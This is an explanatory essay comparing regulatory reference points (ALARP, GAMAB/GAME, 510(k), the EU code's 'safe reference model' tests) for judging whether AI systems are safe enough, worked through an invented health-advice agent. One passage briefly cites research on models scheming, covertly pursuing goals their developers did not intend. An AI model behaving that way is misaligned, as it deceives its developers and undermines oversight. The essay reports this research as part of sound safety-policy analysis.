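# Choosing the reference point for when an AI system is safe enough

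## What it means to call a system safe enough

A reference point is what a regulator compares a system's risk with to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Trains, medicines and gas boilers all kill some of the people who use them, so a regulator who insisted on zero risk would approve none of them. Regulators instead ask whether the risk is low enough, which they can judge only against a reference point. This could be the cost of further precautions, the machine being replaced, a person doing the same job, the ordinary death rate, or a number set in the rules.

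The AI field has no agreed reference point for judging whether a system is safe enough. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some developers compare their models with human performance, while others use an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or competitors' models. The same model could pass one of these comparisons and fail another.

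### Safety as the absence of intolerable risk

The usual engineering definition of safety comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies publish for the committees that write product standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Guide 51 says that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and it advises committees to drop the word wherever it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

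On this definition, safety is a judgement, not a physical property like weight. Two engineers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a system is safe, because they disagree about what risk is tolerable. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists; the decision involves value judgements and varies with the industry and the application. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, adds that anyone making this decision has to answer to whom the risk is acceptable, and given what other considerations.

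ISO/IEC treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes them. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a tolerable risk as one that society as a whole will live with for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly. This definition does not require everyone exposed to the risk to agree to bear it.

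### The working vocabulary

A household gas boiler illustrates the main terms. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For the boiler, this means how likely carbon monoxide is to poison someone and how bad the poisoning would be. The probability depends partly on *exposure*, meaning contact with the hazard. A family that runs a faulty boiler every winter night has more exposure than a weekend guest in the same house. *Residual risk* is the risk left after all safety measures are in place, such as the risk of poisoning in a home with a serviced boiler and a working alarm.

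*Individual risk* is the yearly chance that the system kills or harms one exposed person. HSE put the individual risk of death from gas in Britain in the late 1990s at 1 in 1,510,000, averaged over the whole population. *Societal risk* is the chance of single events that harm many people at once, such as an explosion at a gas storage site that kills dozens of neighbours. An activity can add very little to anyone's individual risk and still cause disasters that the public won't tolerate, and HSE gives railway accidents as an example.

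An *acceptance criterion* is the stated rule for deciding, from a comparison, whether a system is safe enough. One of HSE's guidelines treats a yearly risk of death below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". The national average risk from gas was below that level, but HSE stepped up enforcement anyway because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, leaving their tenants, often young people, at higher risk than the average showed. A criterion therefore also has to state whether it applies to the average person's risk or the most exposed person's.

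The definition of risk leaves two further choices open. One is how to combine probability and severity. Habli gives the common technical answer, which is to multiply them. If each possible outcome *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and kills *d<sub>i</sub>* people, the expected number of deaths is the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>* × *d<sub>i</sub>* over all outcomes. Under that formula, the certain death of five people counts the same as a 1-in-1,000 chance that 5,000 die. ISO/IEC require only a "combination", which leaves room to give the large accident extra weight.

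The other choice is what to count as harm. Guide 51 counts injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli argue that in debates about AI, the word "safety" has spread to cover systemic injustice and existential risk, as well as milder harms to mental wellbeing. They do not judge whether that is progress overall. The broader meaning does limit what a reference point can do, because a comparison of deaths per year leaves out discrimination.

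### Three kinds of reference point

Reference points come in three kinds: the cost of doing more, a comparison with something that exists, and a fixed number.

A regulator who uses cost as the reference point compares the cost of the next precaution with the harm it would prevent. The best-known rule of this kind is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which operators reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If somebody invents a cheap new safeguard, a system that was acceptable last year may no longer be, even though its risk hasn't changed. ISO/IEC therefore call for a review of the tolerable level of risk when technology makes improvements affordable.

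A regulator who compares an AI system with an existing alternative needs a record of how much harm that alternative does. The alternative may be the system due for replacement, as under the railway rule GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"). It may also be a rival product on sale or a person doing the same work, known as a human baseline. This test is too easy to pass if the alternative does a lot of harm.

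With a fixed numerical limit, people can decide whether a system is safe enough without comparing it with anything else. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Some limits are originally derived from comparisons, such as minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which is set at a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

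Older regulators sorted their criteria in much the same way. HSE describes three "pure" criteria: one weighs the costs of a measure against its benefits, one sets a maximum risk for every individual, and one requires state-of-the-art precautions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which covers railways, lets a company show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one, or by estimating the risk explicitly and testing it against a criterion. These criteria fit the three kinds above only loosely, because codes of practice and state-of-the-art rules compare a new system's precautions, rather than its harm, with what already exists. A builder can take every customary precaution and still produce something more dangerous than its predecessor.

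HSE found problems with each criterion when regulators apply it alone to every risk. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk. Limits on individual risk push assessors towards unrealistic worst cases, which leads them to overestimate risk and causes disproportionate spending. A rule requiring state-of-the-art controls everywhere would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. HSE's framework therefore uses all three criteria together.

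### Why general-purpose AI fits these rules badly

All of these rules depend on someone being able to write down what the system is for. Under the railway regulation, a company must define the system's purpose, functions, boundary, interfaces and operating environment before it looks for hazards. Guide 51 also starts with the likely users, the intended use and the misuse that a supplier could reasonably foresee. This is routine for a signalling system, which does one job on a known line.

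A general-purpose AI model can be used for many tasks that its developer did not specify one by one. The same model may draft a contract, repair a computer program and answer a question about chest pain. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little supervision. It might answer the question about chest pain, book the appointment and send the patient's details to the clinic. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most AI risk standards predate such systems and address narrow AI, which is built for one purpose.

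Habli writes that developers of general-purpose models often avoid specifying a purpose or context, and that without one an assessor cannot say which outputs would be hazardous or how likely they are to hurt anyone. For products that come without instructions, Guide 51 bases the intended use on "generally understood patterns of usage". This works less well for a newly released model than for a kitchen knife, because the model's users are still finding out what it can do.

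Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, contrast AI with aircraft and nuclear plants, where engineers build to a specification and the safety argument largely holds until the next design change. Developers of large models discover abilities after training, and behaviour then shifts with prompts, further training and the tools around the model. A company that builds its service on another firm's model may not control when that firm updates it, and so may be unable to keep using the version that passed the assessment. Lee and colleagues grant that traditional safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use) already deal with probabilistic risk and with systems that drift in operation, but they argue that the old methods are insufficient on their own.

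Each kind of reference point is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The value of a precaution depends on how the model is used, and its uses are open-ended. The model has no single predecessor to compare it with. A fixed number has to be stated per unit, such as per flight hour, and it isn't obvious whether the unit for a model should be the user, the query, the completed task or the year.

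Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that nobody can answer "How safe is safe enough?" for AI until society has agreed how much risk it will tolerate, and that vagueness about intended applications has confused that discussion. European rules currently leave much of the question to developers. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories must "describe and justify" how they will determine whether systemic risks are acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, but the clause does not specify what to compare the risk with.

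A deployer can supply some of the missing context by choosing a use. A health authority that uses a general-purpose model to run an advice line gives it a purpose, a population of users and a setting, and the older rules can then apply. But Habli warns that deployers often have too little access to the model and its training data to estimate the likelihood of harm accurately.

### An invented case: the health-advice agent

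In this invented example, a health-advice agent serves 10 million people a year, who each contact it once. It replaces a telephone service that causes 100 avoidable deaths a year, meaning deaths that correct advice would have prevented. The telephone service would cause 50 such deaths if only alert, well-trained nurses staffed it. A rival agent already on sale would cause 80.

The new agent causes 60 deaths a year through ordinary errors, such as telling a caller with the first signs of sepsis to wait until morning. Each year there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a faulty update kills 5,000 people. That risk adds 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 deaths a year on average, for a total of 65.

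| Service | Avoidable deaths a year | Average individual risk of death a year |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone service due for replacement | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rival agent already on sale | 80 | 1 in 125,000 |
| New agent, including the faulty update | 65 on average | about 1 in 154,000 |
| New agent, ordinary errors only | 60 | about 1 in 167,000 |
| Telephone service with alert, well-trained nurses only | 50 | 1 in 200,000 |

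The last column divides the deaths by 10 million users as if they all ran the same risk, though in practice the very ill would face more risk than callers with a cold. The figure of 65 deaths is an average that no actual year would match. In 999 years out of 1,000 the agent causes 60 deaths, and in the remaining year it causes 5,060, which raises a user's risk of death that year to about 1 in 2,000. The case gives only yearly totals for the other services and no cost for making the updates safer.

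## Reducing risk until doing more would cost too much

The ALARP rule, "as low as reasonably practicable", goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a personal-injury claim against the body that ran Britain's coal mines, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" "a narrower term than 'physically possible'". A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

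HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's staff, stresses that this is not an ordinary balancing of costs and benefits, since inspectors presume that the employer will take the precaution unless the employer proves it isn't worth taking. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not.

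SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a British magazine for safety professionals, questions relying so heavily on *Edwards*, a single mining case, because it was a civil claim and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. But the Act uses the same phrase, "reasonably practicable", and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* cites later rulings as well as *Edwards* for the gross-disproportion test.

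### Three bands of risk

Asquith's test compares a precaution with the risk it would avert, but sets no ceiling on the risk that remains. The ceilings came out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power, so that the public, experts and Parliament could comment. HSE published them in 1988 and extended the scheme in 2001 to the other work activities it regulates.

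| Band | Worker's yearly risk of death | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops unless the operator can reduce the risk, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The operator reduces the risk until it is ALARP |
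| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for no more, unless reasonably practicable measures are available |

HSE set the lower boundary at one in a million a year because that hardly adds to the background risk of death, which it put at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. The upper limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers because society imposes the risk on the public for its own wider benefit. The upper limits don't often decide a case. Even in mining and quarrying, the yearly risk of death in 1999/2000 was 1 in 14,564, far below the limit for workers.

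HSE describes these numbers as guidelines to apply with common sense. It has a separate limit for single accidents that kill many people. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors and moving the bands onto its website, but it does not intend to change the principles behind them (HSE, 2025).

### When a cost is grossly disproportionate

An operator in the middle band can refuse a measure only if its cost is too many times larger than its benefit. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' draft summary of HSE's view, puts the rule as a formula. The operator may leave out a measure if:

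cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm it prevents > disproportion factor

The factor is at least 1 and can increase with the size of the risk. HSE has no algorithm for setting it, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. HSE's nuclear inspectors used a rule of thumb from the Sizewell B inquiry, with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

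HSE valued each prevented death at about £1 million in 2001 prices, a figure it borrowed from the appraisal of road-safety schemes. It means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. It isn't the price of a particular person's life. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer because it believed that people would pay more to avoid them.

The operator counts the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safety measure, plus any output lost as a direct result, and subtracts any direct savings. The operator's ability to pay does not count, so a struggling company has to meet the same standard as a rich one. HSE discounts future costs by 3.5% a year but future health benefits by only 1.5%, because people value safety more as they grow richer.

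Inspectors seldom need this arithmetic. They normally start from established good practice, meaning the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for a given kind of case. An operator who wants to use different measures must show that they control the risk at least as well, and HSE will not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to fall below existing standards. Good practice need not be the best available. If a few companies adopt stricter controls, inspectors can't enforce those controls on everyone else until HSE has evaluated and recognised them.

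The health-advice agent's average of 65 deaths a year among 10 million users is 6.5 in a million, inside the middle band. Suppose the operator could have nurses review the riskiest conversations for £10 million a year, and that this would avert 20 deaths. At £1 million per death, the benefit is £20 million, twice the cost. The operator must adopt the check, and even an ordinary cost-benefit test would require it. A higher, more recent value for a prevented death would strengthen the case.

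The check leaves 45 deaths a year, well above the 10 a year that would bring the agent's risk down to one in a million. If a second check costs £30 million and averts 10 more deaths, its cost is three times its benefit. The operator may refuse it if the disproportion factor is 2, but must pay for it if the factor is 10.

Some people's risk can also be intolerable even when the average is not. Suppose 50 of the original 65 deaths are among 100,000 seriously ill users. Their risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the limit for the public, and the cost of reducing it could not justify leaving it that high.

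### "As far as possible" in the EU AI Act

In Britain, employers who use AI already have to apply this reasoning. HSE (2026) considers that their existing duty to identify and manage workplace risks includes the risks from AI. The European Commission proposed a stricter rule in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, which required providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs or education, to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible".

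Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this rule was unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard. They pointed to the EU's medical device rules, which also require risk to be reduced "as far as possible" but let manufacturers stop where further reduction would worsen the ratio of benefit to risk. The draft AI Act omitted that qualification.

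The Commission had already tried a strict reading for devices. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP, and a later version excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that they could not tell when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. This is good evidence that the rule confused companies and encouraged them to hide their cost analysis, but weaker evidence about safety, because Fraser and Bello y Villarino do not compare patient injuries before and after the change.

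In practice, manufacturers satisfied the strict rule by showing that their precautions were "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared that AI providers would do the same, and that the state of the art would be whatever the largest technology companies did. They noted that Google had announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to keep up with OpenAI.

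Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard of reasonableness like the one in negligence law, where a court considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much less useful they would make the activity. A speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. The European Parliament had proposed wording along these lines, with risks reduced "as far as technically feasible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested ALARP as a "third way" between the two drafts. Risk managers already understood it, and the greater the risk, the further it lets the cost of a precaution exceed the benefit. They thought this made it well suited to AI's unlikely but very grave harms.

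They took seriously the objections that the Commission's wording signals that regulators will not tolerate reckless companies, and that a looser standard asks providers, who profit from keeping costs low, to weigh public benefits. They responded by resolving uncertainty in favour of precaution and giving regulators and affected groups a say in the judgement.

The legislators did not adopt ALARP. Article 9 of the final Act, from 2024, requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and to leave only residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable". The duty is somewhat softer because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. But the article contains no test of gross disproportion and gives no reference point for "acceptable". It applies to high-risk systems, so it covers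 a general-purpose model only when the model is part of such a system. Under the 2024 text, it was to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Calculating the stopping point for a model

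*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) puts numbers on ALARP for an AI model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Fraser and Bello y Villarino did not try to do this for AI. Di Francesco and Forest's team, which included HSE staff, defined model risk as the expected cost of acting on the model's outputs. For each true state of the weld, they multiplied the probability of each output by the cost of the decision it would trigger, and added up the results.

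They compared checking a weld with an inspector, with the model alone, and with a hybrid in which the model passed an image to the inspector whenever it predicted one of the two most serious defects. They assumed the inspector was perfect. For a sound weld, the hybrid had the lowest expected cost, at £44 per image, against £93 for the model alone and £350 for the inspector. For a cracked weld, the inspector was cheapest at £1,350 including the repair, against £3,156 for the model alone and £3,441 for the hybrid. If the three types of defect were equally common, the hybrid was the best choice overall only when more than about 84.5% of the welds were sound.

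The model had correctly identified all 60 test images of the defect that is most expensive to repair, but its expected cost for that defect was higher than the inspector's. This is because 60 correct answers don't rule out a small chance of misses, and a miss could lead to a leak costing about £50,000 or a rupture costing several times more. Further testing would reduce that uncertainty and might change which method is best. Di Francesco and colleagues calculated that, for 100 images with this defect, further testing would be worth at most £5,107. They proposed that model risk is ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth.

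This method is useful for deciding how much testing to pay for, but its stopping point is too lenient for ALARP as the British regulators use it. Di Francesco and colleagues stop where costs equal benefits, which is a disproportion factor of 1. A factor of 2, applied to the whole sum, would raise the spending limit to about £10,200. Di Francesco and colleagues consider the method broadly applicable wherever models inform high-consequence decisions, but it needs a complete list of possible states, such as the conditions the weld could be in, and the cost of every mistake. Somebody could perhaps compile such a list for the health-advice agent, illness by illness, but nobody could complete one for a general-purpose model with open-ended uses.

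*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies ALARP to safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It notes that if deploying such a model carries even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity appears to be infinite, and so does the risk. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may deploy the model once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained.

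The arithmetic does not support this, because any reduction in the probability of an infinite harm would also have infinite value in the gross-disproportion test. No cost could then be disproportionate, and the developer could never stop reducing risk. ALARP gives a stopping point only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe. At £1 million per death, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as £8,000 trillion, and reducing their probability by one in a million would be worth £8 billion. The developer would then need to know whether a given safeguard achieves a reduction that small.

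### New technology without settled good practice

For most hazards, good practice determines how far risk must be reduced, but there is little good practice for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues contrast frontier AI with fields where regulations and industry standards already specify what engineers should build. ONR accepts that good practice helps less with novel technology, where it is usually only a starting point.

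In such cases, HSE tells inspectors to apply whatever good practice exists, ask what more the operator could do, and presume that the operator will do it unless a comparison of risk and sacrifice shows otherwise. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance on hazardous installations, adds that the operator must adopt every reasonably practicable option and can't choose a much cheaper one that protects people less. An AI developer would therefore have to justify any available safeguard it rejected, even if no competitor used that safeguard. This is an advantage over a state-of-the-art rule, but it makes the decision depend more on comparing cost and benefit, which is the hardest step to apply to AI.

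### Lost capability as a cost

Many AI safeguards work by making the system do less. A health-advice agent that refuses every question about chest pain avoids giving bad advice about heart attacks but also withholds good advice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would take that loss into account. They cite guidance under which electrosurgical devices need not run at a power too low to work just because low power is safer.

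Some of the loss should be counted as added risk rather than as cost. ONR expects operators to consider whether a safety measure creates new risks. Suppose that the £10 million check on the health-advice agent averts 20 deaths from bad advice but causes delays that kill 15 other users. The net benefit is then 5 deaths averted, worth £5 million. The cost is exactly twice the benefit, so a factor of 2 is just enough to require the operator to adopt the check.

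It is less clear what to do about users who give up on the agent and get worse advice elsewhere. HSE considered a similar case on the railways, where higher fares might push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. It decided that a railway operator need not consider this, because the operator doesn't control how people choose to travel, though the government could properly consider it. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not easily defend a weak safeguard by pointing to what its users might do instead.

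Lost revenue is a harder problem, because if a developer could count all the income it would lose by delaying or restricting a model, the most profitable models would need the fewest safeguards. Under HSE's rules, output lost as a direct result of a measure counts as part of the sacrifice, but the rules were not written for products whose whole commercial value might depend on the ability that makes them dangerous. A regulator who used ALARP for AI would have to decide how much of that value to count.

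### Benefits that nobody can estimate

The formula also requires a figure for the harm a safeguard prevents. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, but this reduction can't go into the formula because it doesn't translate into a number of deaths.

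The faulty update in the health-advice case shows how much an operator's required spending can depend on a guess about probability. Suppose a safeguard would halve the 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an update that kills 5,000 people. It would avert 2.5 deaths a year on average, and with a factor of 2 the operator would have to spend up to £5 million a year on it. That limit rises to £50 million if the true chance is 1 in 100 and falls to £500,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. A few years without a disaster would provide little evidence about which estimate is right.

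When the inputs are uncertain, HSE tells operators to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, and it does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument. Inspectors can also fall back on professional judgement. Because operators bear the burden of proof, they should adopt any safeguard whose benefit they cannot show to be small. This rule works when there are only a few cheap safeguards to consider. Applying it to every safeguard of unknown value would bring back "as far as possible", the rule that ALARP was supposed to improve on. HSE warns inspectors against demanding every conceivable control.

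### Why the upper limit matters

A developer who uses the cost test without the bands can justify any level of risk. A version of the health-advice agent that killed 5,000 people a year would pass the gross-disproportion test if every remaining safeguard cost a hundred times its benefit. HSE's framework would forbid it, because 5,000 deaths among 10 million users is an annual risk of 1 in 2,000, which is in the unacceptable band.

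The proposals for AI are vague on this point. Di Francesco and colleagues ask companies to document that the remaining risk is tolerable, but their calculation only ranks the options by expected cost. Feakins and colleagues expect regulators, users and developers to decide how much residual risk to accept, but suggest no figure. Fraser and Bello y Villarino insist on a separate final judgement, so that a system whose risks are too high for its benefits stays off the market however much its provider has done to reduce them. An upper limit could also come from other sources, such as the risk tiers in the EU's code of practice.

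HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 would be generous for this purpose. The telephone service that the health-advice agent replaces causes 100 deaths a year. The agent could cause up to 1,000 and still count as tolerable, provided that every further safeguard was grossly disproportionate. HSE does aim to maintain or improve existing standards wherever possible, which would count against such a system, but that aim is not part of the numerical test.

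## At least as safe as the system it replaces

HSE's limits would let the health-advice agent be more dangerous than the telephone service, but the French railway rule GAMAB would not, because it makes the existing system's safety the minimum for the new one. *Importance of interchangeability for urban guided transport equipment* (Furlan and Schmidt, 2011) translates the rule as requiring a new system's risk to be "globally at least as good as" the risk of comparable systems already in use. The European railway standard EN 50126 introduces GAMAB as one of three principles for accepting risk, along with ALARP and MEM, and Germany has a very similar rule.

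French law applies the principle, now called GAME ("globally at least equivalent"), to every new metro or tram system and every change to an existing one. The state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, STRMTG, explains how to comply in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). The new system must be as safe as the existing one for passengers, staff and third parties, after allowing for any improvement in engineering practice since the old system was built.

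### The case for comparison

People already live with the old system's risk, so a regulator who uses that risk as the limit doesn't have to work out how much society will tolerate. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that organisations usually treat an existing process as acceptably risky because it fits established norms and accumulated expertise.

The engineers also don't need to estimate the total risk. Suppose a city orders trams identical to those that another city has run safely for five years, except for a new door sensor. The engineers only have to show that the new sensor detects a trapped passenger at least as reliably as the old one.

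Finally, each new version should be at least as safe as the system it replaces. If the health-advice agent replaces the telephone service and causes 65 deaths a year instead of 100, the next version has to cause no more than 65. The gross-disproportion test doesn't include this requirement.

The first of these arguments is the weakest. Chen and colleagues concede that people may accept a process only because it hasn't yet failed badly or because nothing better exists. They add that organisations rarely measure the risks of the process, so the public may know little about what it is tolerating.

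The ratchet also applies to the level of safety, not the number of victims. If the agent's convenience attracts three times as many users and harm grows in proportion, it will cause 195 deaths a year, nearly twice as many as the telephone service. Its operator might reply that many of the new users would otherwise have had no advice. STRMTG rejects the equivalent argument for trams. A tram company can't take credit for attracting people who would otherwise travel by car, which is more dangerous, because that would inevitably lower the safety of future tram systems.

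### Which systems can serve as the reference

A company could pass easily by choosing a dangerous predecessor, so railway regulators restrict the choice. Under the European Commission's railway regulation, a "reference system" must meet four conditions:

- It has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval today.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
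- It runs under similar operational conditions.
- It runs under similar environmental conditions.

If a reference system meets all four, the company can treat the risks from the hazards that system covers as acceptable, and can take the new system's safety requirements from the reference system's analyses or accident records. Where the new system differs, the company has to show that it is still at least as safe, or add safety measures. An independent body assesses the work, but it must not tell the company which method to use.

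The French rules are stricter. STRMTG requires at least two years of operation without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. The company must compare metros with metros and trams with trams, and show that it has found every difference. Proving that each component is safe isn't enough, because safe components can be dangerous in combination.

The telephone service would have trouble meeting these conditions. It appears to have a safety defect, because half of its 100 avoidable deaths would not happen if alert, well-trained nurses staffed it. STRMTG warns that matching an unsatisfactory system does not entitle a new one to operate. Both services give health advice, so their functions are similar, but their interfaces may differ. An agent that communicates by text can't hear that a caller is short of breath, as a nurse can.

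STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), which covers automated road transport in France, normally requires the reference for an automated system to be another automated system. The operator of a first driverless shuttle therefore can't rely on the safety record of ordinary buses, except perhaps for components they share. The operator also has to analyse the particular route, since traffic, speeds and road users differ from place to place. A health regulator taking the same approach would reject the comparison with nurses and ask for a different kind of evidence.

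### What "globally" allows

If the regulator accepts the telephone service as a reference anyway, the result depends on whether the regulator compares the services by total deaths or hazard by hazard.

| Hazard | Telephone service, deaths a year | New agent, average deaths a year | At least as safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 100 | 60 | Yes |
| Faulty update that kills 5,000 | 0 | 5 | No |
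| Total | 100 | 65 | Yes |

The word "globally" suggests comparing totals, and the agent passes that test. If *p* is the yearly chance of the faulty update, the agent averages 60 + 5,000*p* deaths a year, which is below 100 if *p* is less than 1 in 125. The assumed chance is 1 in 1,000, so the true chance could be eight times higher and the agent would still pass.

The agent fails on a hazard-by-hazard reading, because no single event in the telephone service could have killed 5,000 people. French practice is closer to this reading than the rule's name suggests. STRMTG treats collective accidents, which endanger many people at once, such as derailments and fires, separately from individual accidents, which hurt one person, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. A company may not offset worse safety on collective accidents with gains on individual ones. STRMTG justifies this by the severity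 of collective accidents and the public's particular aversion to them.

The French rule allows some trade-offs. A company can compensate for a structural weakness with a stronger component elsewhere, or with an operating rule such as more frequent maintenance. The agent's operator could release each update to 1% of users first, so that a fault that would have killed 5,000 people kills about 50 before somebody stops it. That would reduce the collective risk itself, which forty fewer deaths from ordinary errors would not do.

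STRMTG also considers a purely numerical demonstration inappropriate for a whole transport system, because too many factors interact. A French inspector would therefore give little weight to a comparison of 65 against 100 on its own. The 2025 guide for automated road vehicles is less strict on this point. Its section on "globally" allows assessment by single event, by group of events or in total, and does not repeat the ban on offsetting collective risks.

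### Chains of equivalent devices

American medical-device law uses the same idea. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can bring many kinds of device to market by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness and the company provides evidence that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

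The predicate may have reached the market through a comparison with an older device. A chain of these comparisons can lead back to a product that was sold before the 1976 device law and never had to pass a modern safety review. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023, *The Lancet Digital Health*) traced these chains for AI devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. Some chains started with devices that contained no AI, and in radiology the task that the AI performed often changed along the way. They considered this a safety concern, although they found few recalls that might have involved the AI components. Recalls are an incomplete measure, because a missed diagnosis may never be traced to the software.

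Small losses of safety can also add up over successive updates. Suppose each update to the health-advice agent raises its risk by 2%. The operator's tests can't detect so small a change, so each update passes a comparison with the version before it. After 20 updates, the risk will be 1.02<sup>20</sup> ≈ 1.49 times the original, and deaths will have risen from 65 a year to about 97.

The European Commission's railway regulation has a partial safeguard against this. When a company decides whether a change is significant enough to need the full risk assessment, it must also count recent safety-related changes that it had considered too minor to assess. A regulator could go further and require each version to be at least as safe as both the original and its immediate predecessor. France's preference for recently built reference systems keeps old standards from staying in use, but it doesn't prevent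 drift, since a recent system may already have drifted.

### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

The EU applies a version of the reference-system idea to general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed it, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The comparison rules are in Appendix 2 of that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

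The developer begins by choosing a "safe reference model" for a particular systemic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The reference model must meet three conditions. It must have been on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025, or have passed the code's full risk assessment and been covered in a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. And there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

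The code assumes that developers know enough about their own models to use them as a reference point. They can use another company's model if they have all the information a full assessment would require, including its parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). In practice, this steers developers towards their own earlier models.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it passes three tests:

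- **Scenarios.** After looking for ways the model could cause the harm, the developer foresees none that differ materially from those for the reference model.
- **Benchmarks.** On relevant, quick but state-of-the-art tests of ability, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
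- **Other differences.** The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

To allow for measurement error and missing information, the developer must add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to the last two tests and to its judgement of how well it knows the reference model. The appendix gives no figure for this margin. If the reference model scores 40% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and the measurement could be wrong by 3 percentage points, a cautious developer might require the new model to score below 37%, but another developer could defend a narrower margin.

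If a model passes, its developer doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations of the risk in question, give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. The developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office if the model is among the developer's most capable and passes for every systemic risk identified.

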